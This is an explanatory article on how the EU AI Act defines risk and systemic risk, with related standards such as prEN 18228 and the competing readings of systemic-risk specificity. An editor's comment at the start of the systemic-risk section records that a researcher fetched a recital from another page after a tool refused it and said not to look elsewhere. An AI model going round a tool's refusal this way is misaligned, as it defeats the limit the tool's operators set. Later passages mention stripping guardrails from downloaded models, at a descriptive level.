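# Risk and systemic risk in the EU AI Act, and the international standards behind them

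## How the AI Act came to have two concepts of risk

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions start to apply in stages. The Act bans a short list of AI practices, imposes requirements on AI in sensitive settings such as hiring, policing and border control, and puts separate duties on companies that develop general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as chatbots.

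The AI Act has a general definition of "risk", which covers any harm and combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. It defines "systemic risk" separately, and that term concerns only the most capable general-purpose AI models. The two terms belong to two sets of rules written at different times. The European Commission drafted the first set in 2021 to regulate AI systems according to what people use them for. Negotiators added the second at the end of 2023 to regulate general-purpose AI models, mainly according to how capable they are.

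### Rules for uses

The Commission, the EU's executive, published its proposal on 21 April 2021. The proposal was modelled on European product safety law, which places most obligations on the manufacturer. For AI, most obligations fell on the "provider", the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. The provider's obligations depended on how the system was used. *European Commission Proposes Sweeping New Regulatory Schema for "High-Risk" AI Systems* (2021), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, noted that the draft sorted "uses of AI" into unacceptable risk, high risk, and low or minimal risk.

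Some low-risk uses came with transparency duties and the rest with none, so there were four tiers in practice, and the European Commission still presents the Act that way in its published answers to common questions. The Act bans certain practices, such as some forms of social scoring. High-risk systems may go on sale only if the provider meets a list of requirements, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Chatbots and deepfakes fall under transparency rules, so that people know they are dealing with a machine or its output. Everything else is free of obligations. The European Parliament gave video games and spam filters as examples in its summary of the proposal. The Commission expected no more than 5 to 15 percent of AI applications to be high-risk, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis from the weeks after the political deal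 of December 2023.

Regulators can apply a scheme like this only if they know what a system is for. They can look up the purpose of a program that checks travel documents at a border, but a model that can draft a letter, write computer code and answer medical questions has no single purpose to look up. This gap seemed small in 2021, when the Commission mostly had in mind narrow models, which developers train for one task such as classifying images. In its draft, the Commission expected suppliers of pre-trained models to do little more than cooperate with the companies that built systems on them.

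### Models and systems

The 2021 scheme regulated AI systems, which are distinct from AI models. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as an architecture (the arrangement of its calculations) and trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A system is the model plus other components, including an interface that takes in questions and returns answers. The paper gives the example of ChatGPT, which Italy's data protection authority banned in 2023. ChatGPT was the system, and GPT-3.5 was the model inside it. Under the Act's preamble, similarly, a model becomes a system once someone adds further components, such as a user interface.

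The Italian case also shows why the distinction between a model and a system matters. The authority objected to how OpenAI had collected and processed personal data to train GPT-3.5. The service came back after OpenAI added new disclosures to ChatGPT. But as Sun and colleagues point out, the data may already have affected the model, and the disclosures don't change that. A remedy aimed at one system can leave the model unchanged, and other companies may have built products on the same model.

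The legal boundary between AI models and AI systems is less clear than the example suggests. The Act's definitions, listed on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, include "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model" alone. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different products, but the article doesn't define what makes something a model. This omission is not unusual. Sun and colleagues searched academic papers, regulations, standards and policy documents, and found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms, compared with 43 of models.

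### ChatGPT and the deal of December 2023

EU legislation needs the agreement of the directly elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states. The Council reached its position first, after changing its mind about general-purpose AI. When Slovenia chaired the negotiations, the draft explicitly excluded such AI. France then added a new title for it. The Council's final text, from the Czech presidency, extended some of the high-risk requirements to providers of general-purpose AI and left the details to a later act. The rules still depended on high-risk uses, so a model provider could avoid them by excluding those uses in its terms of use.

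The Council adopted that position on 6 December 2022. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT a few days earlier, and by January it had more than 100 million users.

Parliament was slower, and so had time to react. Its position of 14 June 2023 addressed "foundation models", then the usual name for large general-purpose models. It would have required their developers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. But Parliament put these duties in the title on high-risk uses, which was inconsistent because they applied regardless of how a model was used.

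The talks between the two institutions nearly failed over this. On 10 November 2023, Germany, France and Italy opposed Parliament's approach, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells in *The AI Act is coming*. They wanted codes of conduct instead of rules. Spain, which then chaired the Council, preferred a graduated scheme with stricter rules for high-impact models. Negotiators provisionally settled the point in a 22-hour session on 6 and 7 December. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* describes the outcome as close to a compromise the Commission had offered between the two camps. Negotiators agreed on the whole Act on 8 December.

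Under the deal, every provider of a general-purpose model has to document the model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models also have to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Council's announcement, which Key4biz's *Artificial intelligence act* (2023) reproduces, described this upper group as "high impact" foundation models with capabilities "well above the average". The final text sets a higher threshold, requiring capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

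Critics complained that rules for models abandoned the Act's risk-based approach. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* rejects this complaint, arguing that systemic risks by their nature are not tied to a single use, so a law about risk has to cover more than uses to address them. This seems right but incomplete. Stricter duties still follow greater risk, but the Act applies one test of greater risk to uses and another to models, while using the word "risk" for both.

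### The two definitions side by side

Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of "the probability of an occurrence of ...". The formula is familiar from product safety and contains nothing specific to AI.

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as "a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of ...". The risk must have "a significant impact on the Union market", either because of the models' reach or because of negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to be "propagated at scale across the value chain", which runs from the model's developer, through the businesses that build products on it, to the people who use those products.

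The second definition opens with the words "a risk" and adds conditions about where the risk comes from (the capabilities of certain models), what it affects (the EU market) and how it spreads (along the value chain). A systemic risk is therefore not simply a risk with a high enough probability and severity. A hospital program that reads X-rays and often misses tumours poses a risk that is both likely and grave, but if it runs on a narrow model that can do nothing else, the risk is not systemic, however many patients suffer. A small chance that a leading general-purpose model helps someone to make a biological weapon may well be systemic. Risk that meets the first definition but not the second can be called "ordinary risk", though the Act does not use that label. Whether any risk is purely ordinary is open to argument, because most harms affect a market and spread at least a little.

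"High-risk" is a separate category from "systemic risk", but the term adds to the confusion because it sounds like a lower level on the same scale. An AI system is high-risk because of its use, or because it is part of a product that already falls under EU safety law, whereas systemic risk applies to models. The European Commission's overview of the Act lists four levels of risk for AI systems, and systemic risk is not among them.

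A program that ranks job applicants can be a high-risk system, because hiring is one of the sensitive areas on the Act's list. Its maker owes the high-risk duties whether the program is built on a small model without systemic risk or on one of the most advanced models, which carries systemic risk. In the second case, the model's developer also owes the systemic-risk duties, and would owe them even if nobody had ever used the model for hiring. A tool that suggests recipes, by contrast, is hardly a high-risk system, but it may be built on a model with systemic risk. The European Commission treats AI agents (programs that carry out actions as well as answer questions) in the same way. An agent can count as a high-risk system because of its use, while the autonomy of its underlying model can help determine whether that model carries systemic risk.

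### Technical standards and texts between governments

Both definitions are related to ones in international documents. People often call all such documents "international standards", but they are of two very different kinds.

A technical standard is a document agreed on by experts in a standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which work worldwide, or the European bodies CEN and CENELEC. Standards typically set out terms, test methods or management procedures, and companies don't have to follow them. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested in support of a law. Once its reference appears in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it has a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities presume the company meets the legal requirements the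 standard covers.

Governments also negotiate texts with one another, for instance in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies. Following an OECD text gives a company no presumption of conformity with the Act, but these texts matter because legislators copy them. For example, eucrim's *Spotlight AI Act* reported after the December deal that negotiators had aligned the Act's definition of an AI system with the OECD's, and much of the wording is identical. The law firm Wikborg Rein, in *Update following the 9 December 2023 agreement on the AI Act* (2023), described this as ensuring consistency with international standards. It was using "standards" in the everyday sense of the word, since no standards body wrote the OECD definition. Intergovernmental texts and formal standards are easy to confuse because they borrow from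 each other. Sun and colleagues, who distinguish intergovernmental organisations from standards bodies, traced most of the definitions they found in regulations and standards to a few sources, chiefly the OECD's work and a well-known AI textbook.

### The dates now in force

Most of the Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards meant to help companies comply were not ready in time, and neither were many of the national authorities. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the AI Omnibus, therefore postponed the rules. Systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as the hiring program, must comply from 2 December 2027. Systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, must comply from 2 August 2028. A system on the market before its date is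 exempt unless its design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The Omnibus changed some of the Act's definitions too, but not those of risk and systemic risk. It narrowed the term "safety component", which helps determine whether AI inside a product is high-risk, and added two definitions of company sizes. It also moved machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime and into the EU's machinery law.

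The rules for general-purpose models were not delayed. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the Commission, acting through its AI Office, has had the power since 2 August 2026 to investigate and fine providers of these models. The rules on systemic risk, which negotiators added last, therefore became enforceable sixteen months before the first of the high-risk requirements that the Commission proposed in 2021.

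## Ordinary risk: probability and severity of harm

The definition of risk in Article 3(2) has three elements: a harm, the probability that it occurs, and its severity. The Act does not define harm. The European Commission's *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024), a presentation on the high-risk rules, defines harm as injury or damage, the usual meaning in EU product law, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. For example, if a program that reads X-rays tends to miss small tumours, that tendency is a hazard. The harm is the injury to a patient whose treatment starts too late as a result. The risk combines the probability of that injury with its severity.

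The word "that" in "the severity of that harm" also matters, because it ties each severity to its own probability. The X-ray program might send many patients for a needless second scan and, very rarely, lead to a patient's death. These are two risks. A provider who combined the severity of the needless scan with the probability of the death would make the program look almost harmless.

The definition does not set a unit for probability, which can be per use, per patient or per year. A harm with a one-in-a-million probability per use would still occur about once a day in a program used a million times a day.

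### A definition from product safety

The definition of risk in Article 3(2) of the Act has practically the same wording as the older one in ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for committees that write safety standards. Commission officials pointed out the match in their presentation. They also linked Article 3(2) to the New Legislative Framework, a template for EU product law that 26 legal acts follow, including those on machinery, toys and medical devices. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not define "risk", but its steps for managing risk already resembled those in Guide 51.

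The draft European standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228, repeats the formula and cites the 2014 edition of Guide 51 as its source. According to a note in the sample of the draft in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, probability includes people's exposure to a hazardous situation and their chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. If a radiologist checks every X-ray, for example, the program misses as many tumours as before, but fewer patients are harmed, so the risk is lower.

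### Whose loss counts

ISO 31000, the general ISO guide to risk management for organisations, instead defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". An effect is any deviation from what the organisation expected, for better or worse, so a product that might sell twice as well as planned also carries risk. Commission officials explicitly contrasted the Act's definition with definitions of this type.

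Suppose a recruitment firm uses a program that wrongly marks down applicants over fifty, and as a result 300 people a year lose an interview they should have had. The program saves the firm 500,000 euros a year. Each year there is a 2 percent chance of a lawsuit that would cost 5 million euros, which is an expected loss of 100,000 euros. Measured against the firm's financial objectives, the program has an expected gain of 400,000 euros a year, but that figure doesn't include the harm to the applicants.

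Under Article 3(2), the relevant risk is the risk of harm to those 300 people. It excludes the firm's savings, which are not a harm, and the firm's exposure to a lawsuit. The firm's own risk and the risk to applicants can move in opposite directions. If the firm makes its rankings harder for applicants to challenge, a lawsuit becomes less likely, but the applicants are no better off.

ISO 31000 can also cover harm to people outside the organisation. If an organisation adopts the fair treatment of applicants as one of its objectives, their losses count too. This is optional under ISO 31000, but the Act requires it. prEN 18228 makes the same distinction, stating in its scope that it is not intended for managing the risks organisations themselves face.

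### Two risks with the same expected loss

The most familiar way to combine a probability and a severity is to multiply them. The result is the expected loss, the average loss per use over a very large number of uses. For example, one AI system might cause a harm of 1,000 euros once in 1,000 uses, and another a harm of 1,000,000 euros once in 1,000,000 uses. Both have an expected loss of 1 euro per use, although the second system's harm is 1,000 times rarer and 1,000 times larger.

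| | Frequent, small harm | Rare, large harm |
|---|---|---|
| Probability per use | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Loss when it happens | €1,000 | €1,000,000 |
| Expected loss per use | €1 | €1 |
| Average number of harms in a million uses | 1,000 | 1 |
| Chance of no harm at all in a million uses | practically zero | about 37% |
| Standard deviation of the total loss over a million uses | about €32,000 | about €1,000,000 |

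With the first system, the total loss over a million uses will almost certainly be close to 1 million euros. The provider will see the problem early and can budget for compensation. With the second, there is a better than one in three chance that no harm occurs, and about a one in four chance that it occurs twice or more. A provider could sell the second system for years and believe it was safe. The last two rows assume that each use is independent of the others. Expected loss also does not show whether failures happen together.

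Many people could absorb a loss of 1,000 euros, but a loss of a million would ruin most of them, which is a reason to consider the second system worse. However, the first system harms a thousand times as many people.

Article 3(2) does not settle this, because it defines risk as a "combination" of probability and severity, and multiplication is only one way to combine them. A provider who worries more about large losses could multiply the probability by the square of the loss, and the second system would then score a thousand times higher than the first. A provider who disregards anything rarer than one in 100,000 uses would ignore the second system's harm. Many companies use a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other, and their ranking depends on where they draw the bands. All of these methods fit the wording of the definition. Ignoring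 rare harms regardless of their severity would be hard to defend under the rest of the Act, but the objection would have to rest on the Act's aim of a high level of protection.

Some methods don't use numbers. In prEN 18228, severity is a measure of the possible consequences of a hazard, and according to a note, it need not be numerical. A provider can therefore rate a harm as "serious" or "critical" without giving it a number, but can't then meaningfully multiply the rating by a probability.

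### Risk management under Article 9

In practice, the definition matters mainly for Article 9, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to run a risk management system. It plays little part in deciding which systems are high-risk, because the Act's lists of uses and products mostly settle that. The maker of a program that ranks job applicants, for example, can tell that the rules apply without estimating the probability and severity of harm, and makes those estimates later, as part of risk management.

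The provider first identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks that the system can pose to health, safety or fundamental rights. It then estimates and evaluates the risks that may arise when people use the system as intended or misuse it in reasonably foreseeable ways. For example, an employer might treat the program's ranking as a final decision, even though the provider describes it as advice in the instructions. Once the system is on sale, the provider also has to evaluate risks that show up in data from its use. Finally, it adopts measures against the risks it has found. The process continues for as long as the system is in use, so the provider may have to revise estimates it made before the launch.

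Article 9 ranks the possible measures. Providers must first eliminate or reduce risks through the design of the system, as far as technically feasible. For the hiring program, this might mean removing the applicant's age and anything that reveals it from the data. Where a risk remains, they add controls, such as a mandatory human review of rejected candidates. They must also give employers the necessary information and, where appropriate, training. Guide 51 has a similar three-step method. Warnings come last because they work only if somebody reads them and acts on them.

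Providers must test the system before it goes on the market, using metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set beforehand. The maker of the hiring program might decide, for example, that equally qualified applicants over and under fifty must reach the shortlist at rates no more than two percentage points apart. Setting the threshold first matters because a company that has seen its results will be tempted to find them good enough. Providers must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. A company that must manage risk under another EU law can add these duties to its existing procedures.

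The duty extends only to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or through technical information. The hiring program's maker has to deal with bias in the ranking, but not with the fact that unemployment makes a rejection hurt more.

The provider must judge the remaining risk acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. Neither the Act nor prEN 18228 sets a level of acceptable risk. The draft standard requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptability but leaves the levels to them. It defines acceptable risk as the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". So the provider chooses the threshold, but is supposed to base it on society's values rather than its own appetite for risk. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, described the Act's requirements as deliberately open-ended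 and warned that the gap in standards for assessing and mitigating risk would be difficult to fill.

The definition of risk leaves out benefits, but they may matter when judging whether a risk is acceptable. The EU's Medical Device Regulation allows a manufacturer to weigh a device's risks against its benefits. Suppose an opaque neural network finds more tumours than a simpler program whose reasoning doctors can follow. Under the medical rules, the manufacturer can argue that the extra accuracy outweighs the opacity. The AI Act also applies to such devices but has no equivalent clause, so it is unclear whether the same argument would succeed under it. The argument probably should succeed where the people who bear the risk also get the benefit, because patients could otherwise end up with the program that misses more tumours. It is much harder to see how an employer's savings could make discrimination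 against job applicants acceptable, since the Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights.

### Harm to fundamental rights

Product safety deals mostly with physical injury and damage. Article 9 also covers fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, which are much harder to fit into the formula. *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights*, by Grozdanovski and De Cooman, argued that the Commission's proposal dealt with threats of human rights violations, which are difficult to quantify, while EU law on health and the environment deals with threats of physical harm that scientists can measure. The paper also questioned what evidence, if any, the Commission had gathered when it designed the rules. The Commission had conceded that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce.

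Part of this objection concerns missing data, and testing can supply some of it. A provider can count how often its hiring program ranks older applicants below equally qualified younger ones. The count helps estimate the probability of harm, although whether the difference amounts to unlawful discrimination is a legal judgement. Other violations are harder to detect. People under covert surveillance don't complain about it, so a low number of complaints is weak evidence that it is rare.

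Severity is harder to assess than probability. The legal scholars Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave accept that violations of rights differ in scale and in how blameworthy they are, but deny that anyone can rank them from trivial to serious without running into problems. Their objection rests on the view that an act is either lawful or unlawful. A company that has unlawfully discriminated against someone can't defend itself by saying it did so only slightly, whereas a slightly toxic paint is safer than a very toxic one. Another worry is that risk assessment measures harm across whole populations. If a system works well for 99,990 people out of 100,000 and wrongly denies welfare benefits to the other ten, the average harm is low, but each of those ten has the same right to fair treatment however well the system works for everyone else.

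In response, prEN 18228 changes the definition of harm. In Guide 51, harm includes damage to property and the environment. The draft counts such damage only where it can lead to injury or to a violation of rights. It also adds "interference" with fundamental rights, meaning any impairment of the protection a right provides. The person affected need not suffer any loss or even know about the interference. For example, reading someone's private information without consent is a harm under the draft, whatever happens next.

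This avoids the need to put a price on lost privacy. But if the interference itself is the harm, a system that scans private messages causes harm every time it runs. The probability in the formula is then 1, and the assessment depends entirely on how severe the interference is and whether the law permits it.

The draft helps with that question by distinguishing absolute rights, which no one may ever limit, from qualified rights, which the law allows interference with under certain conditions. A provider could reasonably conclude that no probability of violating an absolute right is acceptable if it can be avoided, and weigh probability and severity only for qualified rights. An annex to the draft covers acceptability criteria for interference with rights. EU courts also consider how serious an interference is when they decide whether it is proportionate, so the law on rights allows for degrees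 more than the objection suggests.

Other replies rely on procedure. A guide by the Danish Institute for Human Rights and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil society group, came out in December 2025. It covers the fundamental rights impact assessments that the Act requires of some organisations before they use a high-risk system. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the guide recommends structured deliberation about how severe and how likely the negative effects are, in which people the system may affect, or their representatives, can take part. This approach keeps both probability and severity, as Article 3(2) requires, but assesses them through discussion instead of calculation.

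These replies make the formula usable for rights, but only to organise a judgement. They don't establish how many wrongful rejections equal one wrongful arrest, and two careful providers could reach different answers. Averages can also still hide harm to small groups unless the provider checks the effects on those groups separately. Article 9 partly guards against this by requiring providers to consider vulnerable groups.

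### Why two ISO/IEC standards were not enough

When the Act became law, companies could already follow two international standards on managing AI, both from 2023. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on AI risk management and builds on ISO 31000. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies and procedures an organisation uses to run its work on AI. A company that followed both might expect to satisfy Article 9, as well as Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system.

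In *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan*, Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues (2023) found that the international standards under consideration partly covered the requirements of the proposed Act. They expected planned European standards to address many of the gaps. But when Soler Garrido examined ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001 for the Commission's presentation a year later, the analysis found many mismatches with the Act, including the standards' definition of risk, their focus on organisations instead of products, their shortage of firm requirements, and gaps in their coverage of the Act's technical requirements.

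*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), explains that the definition matters because existing international work on standards tends to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, while the Act protects individuals. A company that follows a standard designed to protect organisations can therefore miss risks to individuals. The recruitment firm with the biased program, for example, could follow its risk procedure correctly and record a small risk of litigation without considering the harm to applicants.

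Another problem with ISO/IEC 23894 is that it contains only guidance. The JRC notes that such documents can't give a presumption of conformity, since they contain no requirements for a company to meet. ISO/IEC 42001 does contain requirements, including that organisations assess the effects of their AI systems on individuals and society. But the European Commission explains in its *General FAQ* on standards that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system that the Act requires. The Act's requirements apply to the product, and an organisation with an orderly management system can still sell a dangerous product.

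The European Commission turned this view into an instruction in its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which asks CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk systems. The two bodies may build on ISO and IEC standards only if these are compatible with the Act's purpose and approach, including its definitions. This was a predictable departure from the Commission's usual preference for European standards that rely on international ones. The request does not cover the duties for general-purpose models.

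The ISO/IEC documents can still be useful to companies. In early 2026, CEN and CENELEC consulted their members on adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, though CEN and CENELEC did not intend it to become a harmonised standard under the Act.

### The draft European standard

JTC 21, the joint CEN and CENELEC committee on AI, wrote prEN 18228 to fill the gap left by the ISO/IEC standards on risk management. The committee finished the draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission for review. On 7 May 2026 the draft went to public enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies collect comments and vote. The German standards body, DIN, lists a German comment period of 11 September to 11 November 2026 on its page for the draft, *AI Risk Management* (2026). Publication is planned for 30 March 2027.

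That date depends partly on whether CEN and CENELEC hold the usual formal vote. Under an exceptional measure they announced for AI standards (CEN and CENELEC, 2025), they can skip it if the enquiry has a positive outcome. This saves time, but any comments from the enquiry then have to wait for the next version of the standard, so the first version could go into use with known faults.

Approval is not certain, either. The draft standard on quality management, prEN 18286, did not win enough support in its enquiry, which ended in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments. But Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg website on standards and quality, lists prEN 18286 as published in 2026 and prEN 18228 as still under development.

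Critics have also objected to the secrecy of the process. Standards bodies keep ongoing projects confidential, although the results will shape how companies comply with a law on fundamental rights. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The EU's Court of Justice had already ruled in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards.

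After CEN publishes prEN 18228, the Commission must still check it against the Act and publish its reference in the Official Journal before it has legal effect. If CEN publishes on schedule, the Commission will have about eight months to do this before the makers of hiring programs and other listed high-risk systems have to comply on 2 December 2027. Without that reference, those makers will have to show by other means that they meet Article 9.

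## Systemic risk: the definition part by part

<!-- Note for the editor: this section does not use the Commission's Recital 110 page (S3). The researcher opened it after a tool had refused another copy of the recital and said not to look for it elsewhere. What is said here about the recital comes from Khutsishvili and from Hacker and colleagues, so the recital's list of effects is missing. If the refusal did not cover the text itself, the list can go under "Reach or negative effects". -->

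The definition of risk in Article 3(2) applies to any harm, from a needless second scan to a death. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must also be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models, have a significant impact on the Union market because of the models' reach or certain negative effects, and be able to spread at scale across the value chain.

The Act puts these conditions into one long sentence, which is less clear than a list because several phrases could apply to more than one noun. It also does not define "specific", "significant" or "at scale".

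### One sentence, several readings

The definition continues with "having a significant impact on the Union market due to their reach". Grammatically, the risk, the capabilities or the models could have this impact. "Their" can't refer to the risk, because "risk" is singular. The most sensible reading is that the risk has the impact and the models have the reach, although the wording doesn't mark the change from one to the other.

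The definition covers "reasonably foreseeable" negative effects as well as actual ones, so a risk can be systemic before it has harmed anyone, even though a risk "having" an impact sounds like harm that has already happened.

The final clause, "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain", could describe either the risk itself or only the negative effects listed just before it. If it describes only the effects, a risk that affects the market through the models' reach need not be able to spread. Otherwise, every systemic risk must be able to spread. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) quotes the definition with an "and" before this clause, which makes it a condition on the risk. The official text has no "and", but this interpretation is probably still right, because the Code of Practice, the voluntary code of July 2025 that providers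 can use to show compliance, treats the ability to spread as an essential characteristic of systemic risk. The difference would rarely matter, since a model with wide reach usually has a value chain along which a risk can spread.

Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP* summarises a 2025 paper in which the legal researcher Theodoros Karathanasis calls the definition ambiguous, partly because it uses both "high-impact" and "significant impact". According to the summary, this leads to two interpretations of systemic risk, which raise problems about where the risk originates and how far it affects the EU's internal market. Karathanasis worries that providers will exploit the ambiguity, for instance by arguing that a risk is significant but not "systemic".

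The two phrases are easy to confuse. The Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparing what models can do, and the definition doesn't mention impact. A very capable model supplied to only three customers can have high-impact capabilities and, so far, almost no effect on the market. A provider therefore has to assess the origin of a risk and its effect on the market separately.

### The most advanced models

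Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the ...". This is a relative test. The article doesn't name particular capabilities, set a fixed level, or specify how many models count as the most advanced.

It also leaves open the date of the comparison. Under what Hacker and colleagues call the dynamic interpretation, the group changes whenever developers release better models. It might consist of the current top five models in a public ranking. A model could then leave the group because a competitor had released something better, even though its own users, uses and flaws had not changed. It might even have become more dangerous, if its developer had moved staff to a newer model and stopped fixing security holes in the old one.

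Hacker and colleagues prefer a static interpretation, which would compare a model with the most advanced models of August 2024, when the Act entered into force, or with a level that rises only slightly over time. Providers could plan for this, and no model would escape the rules merely because others had overtaken it. The static interpretation also fits better with the Act's threshold for training computation, which stays the same until the Commission changes it.

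The Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models reject a fixed level, however, as Hacker and colleagues acknowledge. The static interpretation also has a drawback, because as models improve, more and more of them will pass any level set in 2024, including cheap models from small companies. The experts who drafted the Code's Safety and Security chapter expected only about 5 to 15 providers to owe the systemic-risk duties, according to a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. They based this estimate on the comparison with the most advanced models, which they called the core of the definition. A level fixed in 2024 would eventually cover far more providers than they expected.

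Either interpretation requires a way to measure capabilities. A study in the Commission's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining results from many existing benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a simpler overall measure. It uses principal components analysis, a statistical method that finds the few dimensions along which the models' scores differ most. This would help show which models are ahead, but it could not show which of their risks are specific to that lead.

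### What "specific" means

"Specific to" can mean "found only in", but people also use it more loosely. Hacker and colleagues distinguish three readings, called here the category, level and capability readings.

On the category reading, a type of risk, such as help with cyberattacks, is systemic only if less advanced models don't pose it at all. On the level reading, less advanced models may pose the same type of risk, but the risk has to be significantly higher in the most advanced ones. On the capability reading, the risk only has to come from a capability that the most advanced models have. Other models may have it too, so even ordinary text generation could count as such a capability.

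Suppose an amateur has a 1 percent chance of breaking into a hospital's network without help, a 2 percent chance with an older model and a 10 percent chance with one of the most advanced models. On the category reading, the risk is not systemic, because the older model also helps a little. On the level reading, it can be systemic, because the advanced model adds nine percentage points and the older one adds only one. It can also be systemic on the capability reading, but that would be true even if both models added the same amount.

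Hacker and colleagues conclude that the level reading prevails. They object that under the category reading hardly any of the risks that worried legislators would count as systemic, because older models can already assist to some extent with cyberattacks, disinformation and bioterrorism. The Code of Practice also supports the level reading, since it always treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as systemic, although less advanced models can also make such weapons somewhat easier to build.

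The capability reading has the opposite problem. Hacker and colleagues would like the law to be this open, but they find too much evidence against it. The Code's list of relevant capabilities includes offensive cyber skills, and the Commission assumes in its guidelines that only the most advanced models have high-impact capabilities. Article 51, on the classification of models, links these capabilities to benchmark results and training computation. Those tests would make little sense if the ability to write a paragraph counted as high-impact.

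The level reading also fits the Act's general definition of risk. Probability and severity both come in degrees, so one model can pose more of the same risk than another. Recital 110, part of the preamble that helps to interpret the Act's binding articles, also describes systemic risks as increasing with models' capabilities, which would be odd if a model could only have or lack such a risk.

The argument is convincing as an account of the current law, but it is strange that, on the level reading, a risk that is equally high in advanced and less advanced models is not systemic, however high it is. "Hallucinations", the false statements that language models present as fact, illustrate the problem. Hacker and colleagues cite one study that found a hallucination rate of 40 percent for GPT-3.5 and 29 percent for its more capable successor, GPT-4. Both models are now old, but if better models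 make fewer errors, the probability of harm falls as capabilities rise, and hallucination looks like the opposite of a risk specific to the most advanced models.

A better model's errors may be more convincing, though, because it may support a false claim with fluent prose and plausible references. People may then be more likely to act on the claim. The severity of the harm, or the probability that an error leads to harm, could rise even as the number of errors falls. Hacker and colleagues consider this a narrow basis for treating hallucinations as a systemic risk, and one that depends on the circumstances.

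Safety measures complicate the comparison further. Developers usually train their most advanced models to refuse dangerous requests, so a well-protected new model may be safer in practice than an unprotected old one. Hacker and colleagues argue that the comparison should ignore such protections, because they are the mitigation the Act requires of providers. Otherwise a provider could use its safeguards to prove that its model posed no systemic risk, and would then have no duty under the systemic-risk rules to maintain them.

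The Act doesn't specify how much higher the risk must be. A tenfold increase would surely be enough, but a provider and the Commission's AI Office could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a 20 percent increase is enough.

### Where the risk comes from

Under the specificity condition, the source of a systemic risk is the model. Chair AI Regulation's *AI Act and DSA*, another summary of work by Karathanasis, describes these risks as originating in the model's capabilities, even before anyone builds an application on it. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, also uses the term "systemic risk", but for risks that arise from how large platforms operate and how people use them.

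In *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, the AI researcher Khutsishvili (2025) objects that the Act assumes the link between capabilities and systemic risk without demonstrating it. Khutsishvili argues that whether a risk leads to harm depends largely on where organisations deploy a model and who oversees it. If the law treats the risk as a property of the model, providers may respond with technical fixes and neglect deployment and oversight.

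This is a fair criticism of Article 3(65), which covers no aspect of deployment except reach and the value chain. It is less fair to Recital 110. According to the passage Khutsishvili quotes, systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach, and can arise at any point in its lifecycle. Some of the other influences the recital lists are properties of the model, such as its reliability, fairness, security and autonomy, and the kinds of input and output it can handle. Others depend at least partly on what people do with the model, including the conditions of misuse, the tools it can access, how the provider releases and distributes it, and whether someone can remove its guardrails.

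A developer could keep one copy of a model on its own servers, where it can block suspicious accounts, and publish another for anyone to download. A user who downloads the model can retrain it to stop refusing requests, and the developer can't take it back. The two copies have the same capabilities, but the published one carries a greater risk, and the recital allows a provider to take that into account. As part of the preamble, the recital can guide the interpretation of "specific to the high-impact capabilities" in Article 3(65), but it can't replace or remove the article's conditions.

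### The Union market

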